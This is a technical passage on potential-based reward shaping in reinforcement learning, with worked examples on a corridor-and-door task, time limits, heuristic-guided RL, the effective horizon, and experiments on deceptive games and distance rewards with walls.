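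The discount factor determines how quickly the penalties for staying behind the door cancel the bonus for going through it. At γ = 0.9, they cancel more than half of it within seven steps. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is 4.95 and each penalty is only 0.05, so cancelling half takes 69 steps. Without discounting, there are no per-step penalties, and the agent loses the whole bonus when the episode ends. An agent that could stay behind the door forever would then keep the bonus. For undiscounted tasks, Ng and colleagues therefore assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state from which no further reward is possible.

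An agent that looks only a few steps ahead counts the shaping reward for going through the door but not all of the later negative shaping rewards that cancel it. If the episode continues behind the door, the shaping rewards over the first k steps add up to 5 × 0.9ᵏ. That is 4.5 after one step and still 1.57 after eleven, when the corridor has not yet given any reward. The corridor has the higher return only when the agent looks at least twelve steps ahead, with 3.14 against 1.41 at twelve steps. This shaped reward is therefore antishaped even though its optimal policy is correct, and its reward horizon is still 12.

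*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes using a language model to supply the shaping, warns that the theorem establishes which policies are optimal but not how fast an agent will find one. A bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

### A perfect potential

The best potential is V*, the value function of the optimal policy. In the fork example, with the same goal reward and discount factor, V* is 3.14 at the start, 3.49 after one step, and 10 on the last square before the goal. It is 0 behind the door.

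With Φ = V*, the shaped rewards are:

- 0.9 × 3.49 − 3.14 = 0 for the first corridor move
- 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 for the last move, into the goal
- 0 − 3.14 = −3.14 for the move through the door

The other corridor moves also earn 0. An agent that considers only the next reward now makes the right choice, so shaping has cut the reward horizon from 12 to 1 without changing the best policy.

The penalty is also larger for more serious mistakes. Stepping back from the second square to the first, if the agent could do so, would earn −0.66, because it would lose only two moves. Going through a door from the same square into a dead end would earn −3.49, because the agent would lose the square's entire value. In general, an action's average shaped reward is its value minus that of the best action available.

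A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ has to be an approximation. At the fork, the approximation can be quite poor as long as the dead end has a lower potential than the next corridor square. Neither move there earns any task reward, so the move to the state with the higher potential has the higher shaped reward. If the designer wrongly gave the dead end a potential of 3 and all the other values were right, going through the door would earn −0.44 and continuing down the corridor would earn 0, so even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly.

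### The converse

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that if F is not potential-based, then for some task reward and some rule for where actions lead, every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is suboptimal for the original task.

The terms of a potential-based shaping reward telescope, so its discounted total is the same along every endless route from a given state. Jenner and colleagues prove the converse, that any shaping reward with this property must be potential-based. With any other shaping reward, at least two routes from some state have different totals. Suppose the totals differ by 1. In outline, we can then construct a task where the agent chooses between these two routes and the total task reward is 0.5 higher on the route with less shaping. The total shaped reward is 0.5 higher on the other route, so shaping makes the agent prefer the worse route.

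The converse means that no other form of shaping is safe under all possible dynamics, but another bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 1 for going through the door, with no later deduction, is not potential-based. It is harmless when the reward at the goal is 10, because the corridor is then worth 3.14. If the reward were only 3, the corridor would be worth 0.94 and the same bonus would make the door optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes misread the converse as meaning that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

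Whether a step penalty can change the best policy depends on whether the task ends. If every non-terminal state has the same potential, Φ = c/(1 − γ), each move that continues the episode adds γΦ − Φ = −c to the reward, the same as a step penalty of c. In a task that never ends, a step penalty is therefore a form of potential-based shaping and cannot change the best policy. On a move that ends the episode, potential-based shaping subtracts the full c/(1 − γ), while a step penalty subtracts only c. This smaller deduction gives the agent an incentive to end the episode.

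The original version of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more, for example that an agent in a grid cannot jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that different actions could lead to the different states that remain possible. So a designer who knows that the task takes place on a grid, but not where the walls are, cannot be sure that a bonus that is not potential-based is safe.

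Some methods avoid this limit by adding other conditions. Bahrpeyma's review describes one called Generalized Reward Matching, which subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode but can do so on a more flexible schedule than a potential allows. Another, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, uses the agent's own value estimates to correct a bonus that would otherwise change which actions are best.

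### Other harmless changes to a reward

More changes to the reward are safe when the environment is fixed and known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues them. The paper mainly concerns inferring rewards from human behaviour, where two rewards that lead to the same behaviour cannot be told apart. The examples in the table use the fork with a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.9.

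| Change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | The ranking of all policies | Double every reward |
| Potential-based shaping | The ranking of all policies and the gaps between them | Give the dead end a potential of 5 |
| Redistribution over next states | Every Q value | If the last move leads at random to one of two goal squares, pay 20 at one and 0 at the other instead of 10 at both |
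| Masking unreachable moves | Everything the agent can experience | Add a reward for walking through a wall |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | The set of optimal policies | Add a bonus of 1 for going through the door |

The last row is the broadest, and includes potential-based shaping as a special case. To make such a change, a designer can choose any new value function, Ψ, and then set the new reward R₂ so that

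E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality only for the actions that were already optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove that these transformations are the only ones that leave the set of optimal policies in a given environment unchanged. Checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, so it is of little help to a designer who has yet to solve the task. Potential-based shaping requires no such knowledge.

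Preserving the optimal policies may also not be enough for an agent that is still learning. Suppose a policy takes the corridor and reaches the goal on one attempt in five, for an expected return of 0.63. Under the task reward, this policy is better than going through the door, which returns 0. With the door bonus of 1, it is worse than going through the door, although the best policy has not changed. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking of policies may be prudent, because practical learning methods are not guaranteed to find the best one. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if they differ only by potential-based shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling.

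### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. Their distance example is an open grid in which every step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. An attempted step makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress, so they estimate the value of a state as

Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. A state 8 squares from the goal has a potential of −10.

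In their subgoal example, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. After it has collected n flags, the potential is

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent receives a reward for each flag, as it would with a progress bonus, but the potential keeps the total the same for every policy.

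Both formulas assume that the agent can still finish the task from where it is. The distance formula also ignores walls, which did no harm in the original grid because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar observe, the distance in an open grid equals the length of the shortest path.

Suppose instead that the goal is four squares to the right of the fork, behind a wall. The 12-step corridor goes four squares up, four across and four down. The door opens onto a blind alley that runs three squares straight towards the goal and stops at the wall. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, it is −4 at the fork, −3 just inside the door and −1 at the end of the alley. It falls along the first part of the corridor, to about −5.7 at the first corner. Φ is high in the alley because it depends only on the distance to the goal, even though the wall blocks the way.

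With γ = 0.9, the agent receives a shaping reward of 1.3 for moving through the door and about 0.29 for its first move in the corridor. After three moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 3.27 in the alley and 0.36 in the corridor. Both totals eventually reach 4, because the potential at the fork is −4, but the agent receives most of it much sooner in the alley.

A potential based on the shortest path corrects this. The potential is −12 at the fork and −11 on the next corridor square. No path leads from the alley to the goal, so the designer has to choose a potential for the alley squares, which should be low. If it is −20, the agent receives a shaping reward of −6 for going through the door and 2.1 for entering the corridor. The shortest-path calculation also has to account for moves that the agent cannot undo. If it treated the door as two-way, it would give the first alley square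 a potential of −13.

Subgoal potentials can have a similar flaw. In a box-pushing puzzle, a potential equal to the number of boxes on their targets rises when the agent pushes a box onto its target, even if that push blocks the only route for another box. To give such a position a low potential, the designer needs a way to recognise that the puzzle can no longer be solved.

Designers can also use other AI models to estimate how close a state is to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that handles both images and text, and keeps improving the potential during training. The ranking of policies stays the same even when the model's estimates are wrong. Bahrpeyma explains that the telescoping sum works with a changing potential only if the same potential is used when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves.

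## Where the potential-based guarantee stops

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero wherever an episode stops. Even then, the guarantee doesn't limit how often an agent enters dead ends while learning, and it fails if the designer also shortens the agent's horizon.

### Potential left over at an exit

Grześ gives a small example in which potential-based shaping changes the best policy. From a state with a potential of 0, one action leads to an exit with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another action leads to an exit with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Both exits end the episode. The shaped rewards are

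1000γ for the worse exit

100 + 10γ for the better exit

The worse exit has the higher shaped reward when 990γ > 100, so the agent prefers it whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Most tasks use a much higher discount factor.

Shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an N-move episode. The first term can change which policy is best because the agent influences where the episode ends. If both exits have a potential of 0, that term is 0 and the shaped rewards are 0 and 100.

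Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move, but this does not solve the problem. If the potentials of 1,000 and 10 belong to the states just before the two exits, the agent receives 1000γ for its first move towards the worse exit, and no later shaping reward cancels it. The worse route then has a return of 1000γ, and the better one only 10γ + 100γ = 110γ. If the exits instead have a potential of zero, the last move on the worse route has a shaping reward of −1,000, so the worse route has a return of 0 and the better one 100γ.

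Without discounting, any constant potential C at the exits is safe as long as it is the same at every exit. With discounting, the constant adds γᴺC to the return of an N-step episode, so a positive C rewards the agent for ending the episode early, as a step penalty does. A potential that the agent learns during training is not automatically zero at an exit, and Bahrpeyma says the designer has to set it to zero there explicitly.

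### Time limits

Training programs often cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, and Grześ's rule also applies to these cut-offs. The state where the episode stops gets a potential of zero for that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

In the fork with a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 3.14. If the agent can wander behind the door until a time limit at step 12, and the dead end keeps a potential of Φ at the cut-off, the agent finishes with 0.9¹²Φ, or about 0.28Φ. The door is then the better choice once Φ exceeds 11.1.

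Zero is the right value only if the learning method treats the cut-off as a real ending. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a software interface for training environments, distinguishes termination, after which no more reward is available, from truncation, an arbitrary cut-off. After truncation, the learning method adds an estimate of the final state's value because the agent could have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this partial-episode bootstrapping.

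Under shaping, the correct estimate for the final state is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), which already includes the repayment of the potential. The last shaping reward should therefore use the state's usual potential, so that the two cancel:

γΦ(s_N) + γ(V(s_N) − Φ(s_N)) = γV(s_N)

Setting the potential to zero as well would make the agent repay it twice.

The zero rule also removes information that could help the agent. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider a task that gives a reward only at the goal. If the potential is set to zero whenever an episode ends, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. Their method keeps the potential at the end of the episode and trains two learners on the same experience. One learner chooses the actions and trains on the shaped reward, whose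 optimal policy may be wrong for the task. The other trains on the task reward alone and supplies the final policy.

Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner converges to the best policy if it can learn from actions it did not choose and exploration never rules out any action. The first learner may still enter an overrated dead end repeatedly during training. This could easily happen with their potential, the value function of a simplified model of the task, because such a model may treat a one-way door as two-way.

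### Negative potentials and crashes

A common choice of potential is minus the distance to the goal. If the potential is set to zero when an episode ends, every ending gives the agent a positive shaping reward, including a crash. Without discounting, an agent 20 steps from the goal immediately earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−20) = 20 by crashing, while a step towards the goal earns −19 − (−20) = 1.

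Over a full episode, the shaping still favours neither crashing nor walking to the goal. An agent that walks earns a shaping reward of 1 on each of 20 steps, which matches the 20 it would get from crashing, so the task reward at the goal makes walking better. But an agent that looks fewer than 20 steps ahead prefers the crash. To deter an agent that looks only one step ahead, the designer would need a crash penalty of more than 19, and a larger one at greater distances.

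Repeated crashes do not correct this preference, because the crash has a shaped return of 20 and each repetition confirms the agent's estimate. The agent stops preferring the crash only once its estimate for walking rises above 20, which requires it to reach the goal and learn the value of the steps leading there. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar effect in a gridworld with large negative potentials, where the agent in some runs kept returning to a spot where a time limit had once ended an episode.

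A low potential for a dead end can have the same effect. In the blind-alley example, with γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in the alley meant that going through the door earned −6, which was enough to deter a short-sighted agent. Suppose the alley contains a pit, and the agent falls in on its next move. The fall earns 20, so the two moves are worth −6 + 0.9 × 20 = 12 at the fork. Two moves along the corridor earn only 3.9, so an agent that looks two steps ahead now chooses the alley.

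Minus the distance to the goal is the right value function for a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 and episodes end only at the goal. When episodes can also end elsewhere, a potential between zero and the goal reward is safer. Müller and Kudenko derive this range for an agent whose Q values all start at zero, in a task that gives no reward before the goal. Within this range, reaching the goal raises the agent's Q-value estimate, and ending anywhere else lowers it. The task reward must be higher at the goal than at other endings, because potential-based shaping cannot create that difference.

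With a goal reward of 10, for example, the designer could use Φ = 10 − 0.4d, where d is the distance to the goal, and set Φ to 0 in dead ends. At 20 steps from the goal, Φ is 2, so a crash gives a shaping reward of −2. With γ = 0.99, a step toward the goal gives about 0.38.

With a lower discount factor, positive potentials can produce a negative shaping reward for a correct move. A step forward earns a positive shaping reward only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)Φ/γ. With γ = 0.9, the correct move from two steps away to one step away earns 0.9 × 9.6 − 9.2 = −0.56. Crashing instead would still be much worse, at −9.2.

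### Unlearning an overrated dead end

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting a table of Q values at the potential shows what happens when the designer gives a dead end too high a potential. After a move from s to s', the agent that receives shaping rewards corrects its entry in proportion to

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The agent that starts at the potential has entries that are higher by Φ, so its correction is in proportion to

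r + γ max (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These expressions are equal, so the agents make the same first correction. If all their corrections so far have been equal, the next one is too.

A dead end with too high a potential therefore keeps attracting the agent until enough visits have lowered the agent's estimate of its value. Suppose the designer gives every corridor square its correct value but gives the space behind the door, where the agent's next move ends the episode, a potential of 5 instead of 0. With γ = 0.9, the unshaped agent starts with value estimates of 3.14 for both moves at the fork and 5 for the space behind the door.

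The corridor entries are already correct and never change. Suppose the agent always takes the move with the higher value and tries the door first. The door's entry moves towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent chooses the door again. Each fall also lowers the entry for the state behind the door. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves an entry a tenth of the way to its target. The door's entry peaks at about 3.4 and drops below the corridor's value of 3.14 after the eighth fall. With a learning rate of 0.01, the agent falls 69 times before it switches to the corridor.

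In a simulation, 69 falls do little harm. But if the agent is a physical robot that the first fall would destroy, that fall would end its training before it learned to avoid the door.

Lowering every potential is a poor remedy because, as Wiewiora points out, an agent whose Q values start below their true values can take exponentially long to find a goal. In environments without randomness, high starting values keep the time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The designer should therefore give suspected dead ends a low potential and keep it high along plausible routes. For an agent with a table of Q values, Wiewiora recommends starting the table at the potential and leaving out the shaping rewards.

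Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, so these counts may not apply to deep reinforcement learning. In a network, one update can change the estimates for many states at once.

### Potentials that change during training

The guarantee can also hold when the potential changes during training, but this is harder to ensure for the many agents that store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose the potential behind the door rises from 5 to 10. With γ = 0.9, a move from one state behind the door to another should earn −0.5 under the old potential or −1 under the new one. If a program updates only the potential of the state the agent arrives in, the stored move earns 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. The agent then appears to gain this amount for each such step in the dead end, and no later move cancels the gain.

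Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recalculating both potentials with the current function. Recalculating gives a valid potential-based reward at any one moment, but the agent's target changes with each update. Bahrpeyma leaves open whether a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, which learns its potential from a vision-language model and recalculates stored rewards, satisfies the proof's conditions.

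The guarantee also may not hold when the potential depends on the agent's own estimates. The proof then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's state, so it does not establish that the best policy in the original environment is unchanged. Bahrpeyma describes one such method, dynamic potential-based advice. It was introduced in 2015, and other researchers later showed that it could change the best policy. Its replacement leaves the reward unchanged and advises the agent on which actions to choose, with an influence that fades during training.

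### Heuristics that shorten the horizon

With an accurate potential, an agent can choose well by looking only a step or two ahead. An ordinary learning method does not exploit this, because it keeps the original discount factor and still tries to account for rewards far in the future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lower the discount factor as well. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the best return available from state s, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent trains with the reward and discount factor

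r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s')]

γ̃ = λγ

In effect, the agent values the next state as a weighted average of its own estimate, with weight λ, and the heuristic, with weight 1 − λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the agent judges each move only by the immediate reward and the heuristic value of the next state.

The guarantee fails for this reward because of mismatched discount factors, not because the reward lacks a −h(s) term. Cheng and colleagues show that an agent with the ordinary potential-based reward and the lower discount factor would face an equivalent task. In that task, the potential difference uses γ while the agent discounts by λγ, so the potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel.

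The earlier fork example shows this effect when h overrates the dead end. Here γ = 0.9, and h is correct everywhere except behind the door, where it is 5 instead of 0. The table gives the value of each choice under the reshaped reward.

| λ | Discount factor | Door, episode never ends | Door, next move ends the episode | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 4.09 | 2.25 | 3.14 |
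| 0.8 | 0.72 | 3.21 | 0.90 | 3.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.37 | 0.45 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 3.14 |

If the agent can stay behind the door forever, going through it is the best choice for any λ below about 0.81. Under ordinary potential-based shaping, later shaping rewards would cancel the 4.5 the agent gets for entering. At λ = 0.5, they are discounted so heavily that they cancel only 0.41 of it. Entering is then optimal for the reward the agent trains on, so more training does not help.

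Cheng and colleagues divide the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return into regret, which comes from solving the reshaped task imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving a task that differs from the original. Reducing λ makes regret easier to eliminate but can increase bias. An agent that learns to take the door at λ = 0.5 has no regret and a bias of 3.14, the entire value of the task.

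Their upper limit on the bias has two parts. One grows when the heuristic underrates states along the best route. The other grows when it overrates states that the agent's own policy visits. To control the second part, they define a heuristic as improvable if, in every state,

max E[r(s, a) + γh(s')] ≥ h(s)

where the maximum is over actions. In other words, at least one action must justify the heuristic's estimate when the agent looks a single step ahead.

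To pass this test, a heuristic must be 0 or less throughout any dead end that offers no reward. Suppose the highest heuristic value behind the door is 5. Every move from the state with that value leads to a state valued at 5 or less, so the left-hand side is at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is too low.

The value function of any real policy is improvable, even that of an agent acting at random, because no policy can get a positive return from such a dead end. But an improvable heuristic can still be poor. Cheng and colleagues use a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right, through a step with a penalty of 0.2. Two moves left lead to an absorbing state, with a reward of 0.1 for entering it. At λ = 0.5, the value function of a short-sighted policy does not guide the agent to the best policy, because its values for the states on the right are too low. The value function of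 a random policy does, although the random policy earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted one.

Heuristics borrowed from route planning tend to overrate states, which is the dangerous kind of error. Planning algorithms such as A* use "admissible" heuristics, which never underestimate how good a state is. Straight-line distance, which overrated the blind alley, is a standard example. Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimistic estimates instead and show how to build them from recorded data.

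The method also raises λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent eventually faces the original task. A bad heuristic then slows learning without changing the final optimum, although the agent may still enter the dead end many times. In tests on five simulated robot tasks, the method generally sped up learning, but the gain was small on one task, and on another the agent may have settled on a worse policy. In a further test on a hopping robot, performance fell when λ was above 0.98, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the shorter horizon.

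### The effective horizon

How much lookahead a task requires depends on both the distance to the goal and what happens after a mistake. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure this with an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step, GORP tries every sequence of the next k actions m times, finishing each trial with random actions. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

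With A actions and T steps in the task, GORP needs T²Aᵏm steps of experience, which equals T²Aᴴ when

H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H at which GORP finds the best policy at least half the time. Laud and DeJong's reward horizon depends only on rewards within the lookahead, whereas GORP also uses later rewards if random actions can reach them.

The effective horizon H at the fork depends heavily on what a wrong action does. Suppose there is no discounting or step penalty, the goal gives a reward of 10, and each corridor square has one right action and one wrong one. If a wrong action only wastes a step and the time limit is long, random actions almost always reach the goal. Trying each move once is then enough to show that the corridor is better than a door with a bonus of 1, so H is about 1.

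If every wrong action ends the episode, random actions complete the corridor once in 2,048 attempts. Without a bonus on the door, GORP can still succeed with k = 1, but it needs thousands of trials. With a bonus of 1, no number of trials is enough at k = 1, because the corridor's average return is about 0.005, which is less than the bonus. GORP has to try sequences of at least nine actions, since nine leave three random moves and raise the average return to 10/8 = 1.25. The effective horizon is close to the full 12 steps with or without the bonus.

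Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 environments without randomness, drawn from Atari games, other video games and small grids. In 104 of them, the action that was best when followed by random play was also the best action overall, so k = 1 was enough. PPO, a policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 but only 15 of the other 51. Across the environments each method solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual amounts of experience needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network.

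In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the measure to environments with randomness. They added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat, and trained a related algorithm, SQIRL, which explores at random and then looks a few steps ahead using estimated values. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. The two studies make a good case that ordinary deep reinforcement learning succeeds mainly where random behaviour already gives useful information, and it gives little in an environment full of dead ends.

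The effective horizon, H, is less informative about shaping. GORP compares full returns, so potential-based shaping with a potential of zero wherever an episode stops adds the same constant to every trial GORP compares and cannot change H. Shaping can still help methods such as DQN, which update their estimates after individual moves. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan made 77 shaped versions of 33 grid environments and compared the change in learning time predicted from H with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a fixed window. Calculating H also requires a complete table of the environment's states and moves, so a designer can use it to check a small test version of a task but usually not the full one.

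## Training experiments in environments built to mislead

Calculating which behavior a reward encourages doesn't show what a particular agent will learn from it. To find out, several research groups have trained agents in environments built so that the reward at first leads away from the intended outcome. In most of these environments, the intended outcome still earns the most reward overall, so any failure to reach it comes from the agent's learning method. The experiments can show that standard methods fail under these conditions, but not how often ordinary shaping creates them, because the researchers chose the environments to cause trouble.

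### Traps for planning programs

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues wrote a set of small arcade games for *Deceptive Games* (2018) and ran 36 programs from a general game-playing competition on them. These programs plan instead of learning. Each program has a forward model, a simulator that correctly predicts the result of any move, but has only 40 milliseconds to choose a move. A program with unlimited time could try every sequence of moves and no game could mislead it, so the games test the shortcuts that programs take to save time.

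A greed trap catches players that look only a few moves ahead, by offering a small early reward for a move that puts a larger, later reward out of reach. The clearest example is *SisterSaviour*, in which scorpions guard three hostages. Killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1. Only a player that has rescued all three can defeat a scorpion, which earns 14 points, and a player that has killed the hostages loses the game. Killing even one hostage therefore leads to a dead end. This reward is antishaped in the strict sense, although the points are the game's own score and were not added to help the player.

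A smoothness trap misleads search methods that rely on good plans being similar to other good plans. In *DeceptiZelda*, the best route runs past moving enemies, so most plans similar to it end in death. A program that samples a few plans and searches near the most promising ones tends to stop exploring that route.

A generality trap exploits rules of thumb. In *WaferThinMints*, every piece of food earns a point until the tenth, which kills the player.

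The table shows how many of the 360 runs for each level met the researchers' standard for good play, usually a minimum score.

| Game | Tempting choice | Can the player undo it? | Runs that met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 1 | Take the path with a few coins nearby | No, a wall closes | 116 |
| *SisterSaviour* | Kill the hostages | No, and the game is lost | 14 |
| *DeceptiZelda*, level 1 | Leave by the safe exit | No, the game is over | 4 |
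| *WaferThinMints*, no exit | Eat a tenth piece | No, the player dies | 235 |
| *WaferThinMints*, with exit | Leave before eating nine | No, the game is over | 48 |
| *Flower* | Pick flowers before they grow | Yes | 133 |
| *Invest* | Keep points instead of investing them | Yes | 124 |

Both paths in *DeceptiCoins* lead to a winning exit, so the lower-scoring one is a dead end only if the task is to get the highest score.

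Different methods failed on different games. In a second round, with 25 of the programs and 20 runs each per level, a tree-search program called NovTea succeeded at *SisterSaviour* in 12 of its 20 runs. The five genetic algorithms, which evolve sequences of moves by altering the best ones so far, succeeded in one of their 100. On the two levels of *DeceptiZelda*, the genetic algorithms did better than the other programs, with 11 successes in 200 runs against 13 in 800. The type of trap did not always predict which programs would fail. A simple program called Greedy Search took the richer path in all 10 runs of the first *DeceptiCoins* level, while 16 other programs never took it.

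The counts are a rough measure of deception. A program that failed at *SisterSaviour* may have killed the hostages, or a scorpion may have caught it. Most games also have no version without the bait for comparison. *WaferThinMints* comes closest to a controlled comparison, and adding an exit cut the successes from 235 to 48. But the programs that left early had won the game, and leaving may be reasonable for a program built to win, even if it misses a few more points.

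Anderson and colleagues conclude that one could build a game to defeat any program on their list. A trap's difficulty depends on which program is playing, so the failure rates of these 2018 planners do not apply to other methods.

### A learning agent in the same games

*Superstition in the Network* tested a learning agent on four of these games in 2019. It used A2C, a policy-gradient method that also trains a network to estimate the value of each state. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and had no forward model. On each level, the researchers trained five agents from different random starts for five million frames each, using A2C's default settings. They say they "designed the games for the algorithms", which is a fair way to look for weaknesses but doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are.

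The table compares the average scores with those of six planners.

| Game | A2C | Worst planner | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 2 | 3.79 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 3 | 2.0 | 1.23 | 4.0 |
| *WaferThinMints* | −6.21 | −5.15 | 8.75 |
| *Flower* | 229 | 7 | 605 |
| *Invest* | 70 | 1 | 190 |

The three levels of *DeceptiCoins* present the same choice on increasingly large maps. The agents learned the richer path quickly on the first and took several times longer on the second. On the third, they settled on the poorer path, which begins right beside the starting square. The bait was the same throughout, so the result fits the earlier calculation in which a longer corridor made the door harder to unlearn. Taking the poorer path is irreversible within an episode. The agents could choose again in the next one, but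 training eventually made them too unlikely to try the other path.

*WaferThinMints* is the only one of the four games with an outright terminal failure. Eating the tenth mint costs 20 points and kills the player, and a waiter keeps putting new mints down at random. A player that has eaten nine can be boxed in and forced to eat another, so a good player avoids filling up until near the end. The agents instead rushed to the room with the first mints, ate there, and then dodged the waiter until he trapped them. They were still improving when training stopped, so too little training may partly explain their poor score.

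In *Flower*, a flower is worth up to 10 points if the player lets it grow. Early in training, the agents were slow to reach the flowers, so the flowers had time to mature. As the agents found a faster circuit, they picked the flowers younger and their scores fell. This was reversible, since the flowers grow back and an agent only has to wait, but learning had stalled at a policy that small changes did not improve.

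*Invest* lets the player hand points to three bankers, who later return more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. Untrained agents bumped into all three by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the bankers, because investing loses points at once and the repayment comes much later, and their score dropped. Eventually they went back to using only the green banker, although the red one yields twice as much profit per time step. All five agents also walked to a far corner after each investment and waited there. The walk took about as long as the repayment, and the researchers compare this habit to the "superstitious" movements of pigeons fed by a machine at fixed intervals.

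These scores, like those in the planning study, are the games' own rewards, not rewards added to help the agents learn. The study shows that a method popular at the time, with standard settings, could get stuck in several ways, only some of which involved a choice the agent could not undo. The researchers noted that newer variants might already have solved the games.

### Distance rewards and walls

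A misleading shaped reward can look ordinary. In *Keeping Your Distance*, the task reward is 1 if an episode ends close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward replaces the 0 with the negative of the remaining distance, so a failed attempt scores higher the nearer it ends to the goal.

This reward is closely related to potential-based shaping that uses the negative of the distance as the potential. Without discounting, a failed episode gets the same total reward, up to a constant, as it would under that shaping if the designer forgot to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

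A wall is enough to create a local optimum, as in the blind-alley example. An agent that gets only partway around the wall ends the episode farther from the goal than one that stays pressed against it.

The researchers' remedy, called sibling rivalry, estimates these spots from the agent's own behaviour. It runs the current policy twice from the same start towards the same goal, and each run treats the other's end point as a place to avoid. A failed run earns

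min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other run's end point)

Suppose one run ends against the wall, 3 units from the goal. If a second run ends beside it, 3.2 units from the goal and 0.3 from the first run's endpoint, the second run earns −2.9. If it instead ends 6 units from the goal and 5 from that endpoint, it earns −1. The plain distance reward would give −3.2 and −6, ranking the outcome nearer the goal higher. As more runs end at the same spot, ending there tends to earn less.

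The algorithm always learns from the run that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the nearer one only if that run succeeded or if the two ended within a set threshold of each other. Failed runs can receive at most 0, so a successful run always gets a higher reward, and the correction disappears once both runs reach the goal.

The researchers tested the method in a maze with a moving point and in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the number of training runs, out of five, in which the agent found the goal. PPO is again the policy-gradient method. One comparison method adds a reward for surprising outcomes. The other, hindsight replay, treats the place a failed run reached as if it had been the goal.

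| Method | Reward for the task | Point maze | Robot maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Plain distance | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with sibling rivalry | Corrected distance | 5 | 5 |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | Success only | 1 | 2 |
| Hindsight replay | Success only | 1 | 3 |

With the plain distance reward, the point agent reliably learned to use a corridor along the top of the maze that never led to the goal. There is no comparison with PPO trained on success alone, which might well have failed in every run too, so the table shows that the distance reward didn't help PPO, but not that it did harm. Sibling rivalry also needs a well-chosen threshold. In the point maze, a low threshold made the agent wander too much, and a high one let it get stuck in the top corridor again. The range of good values shrank as the researchers lengthened the arms of a U-shaped maze.

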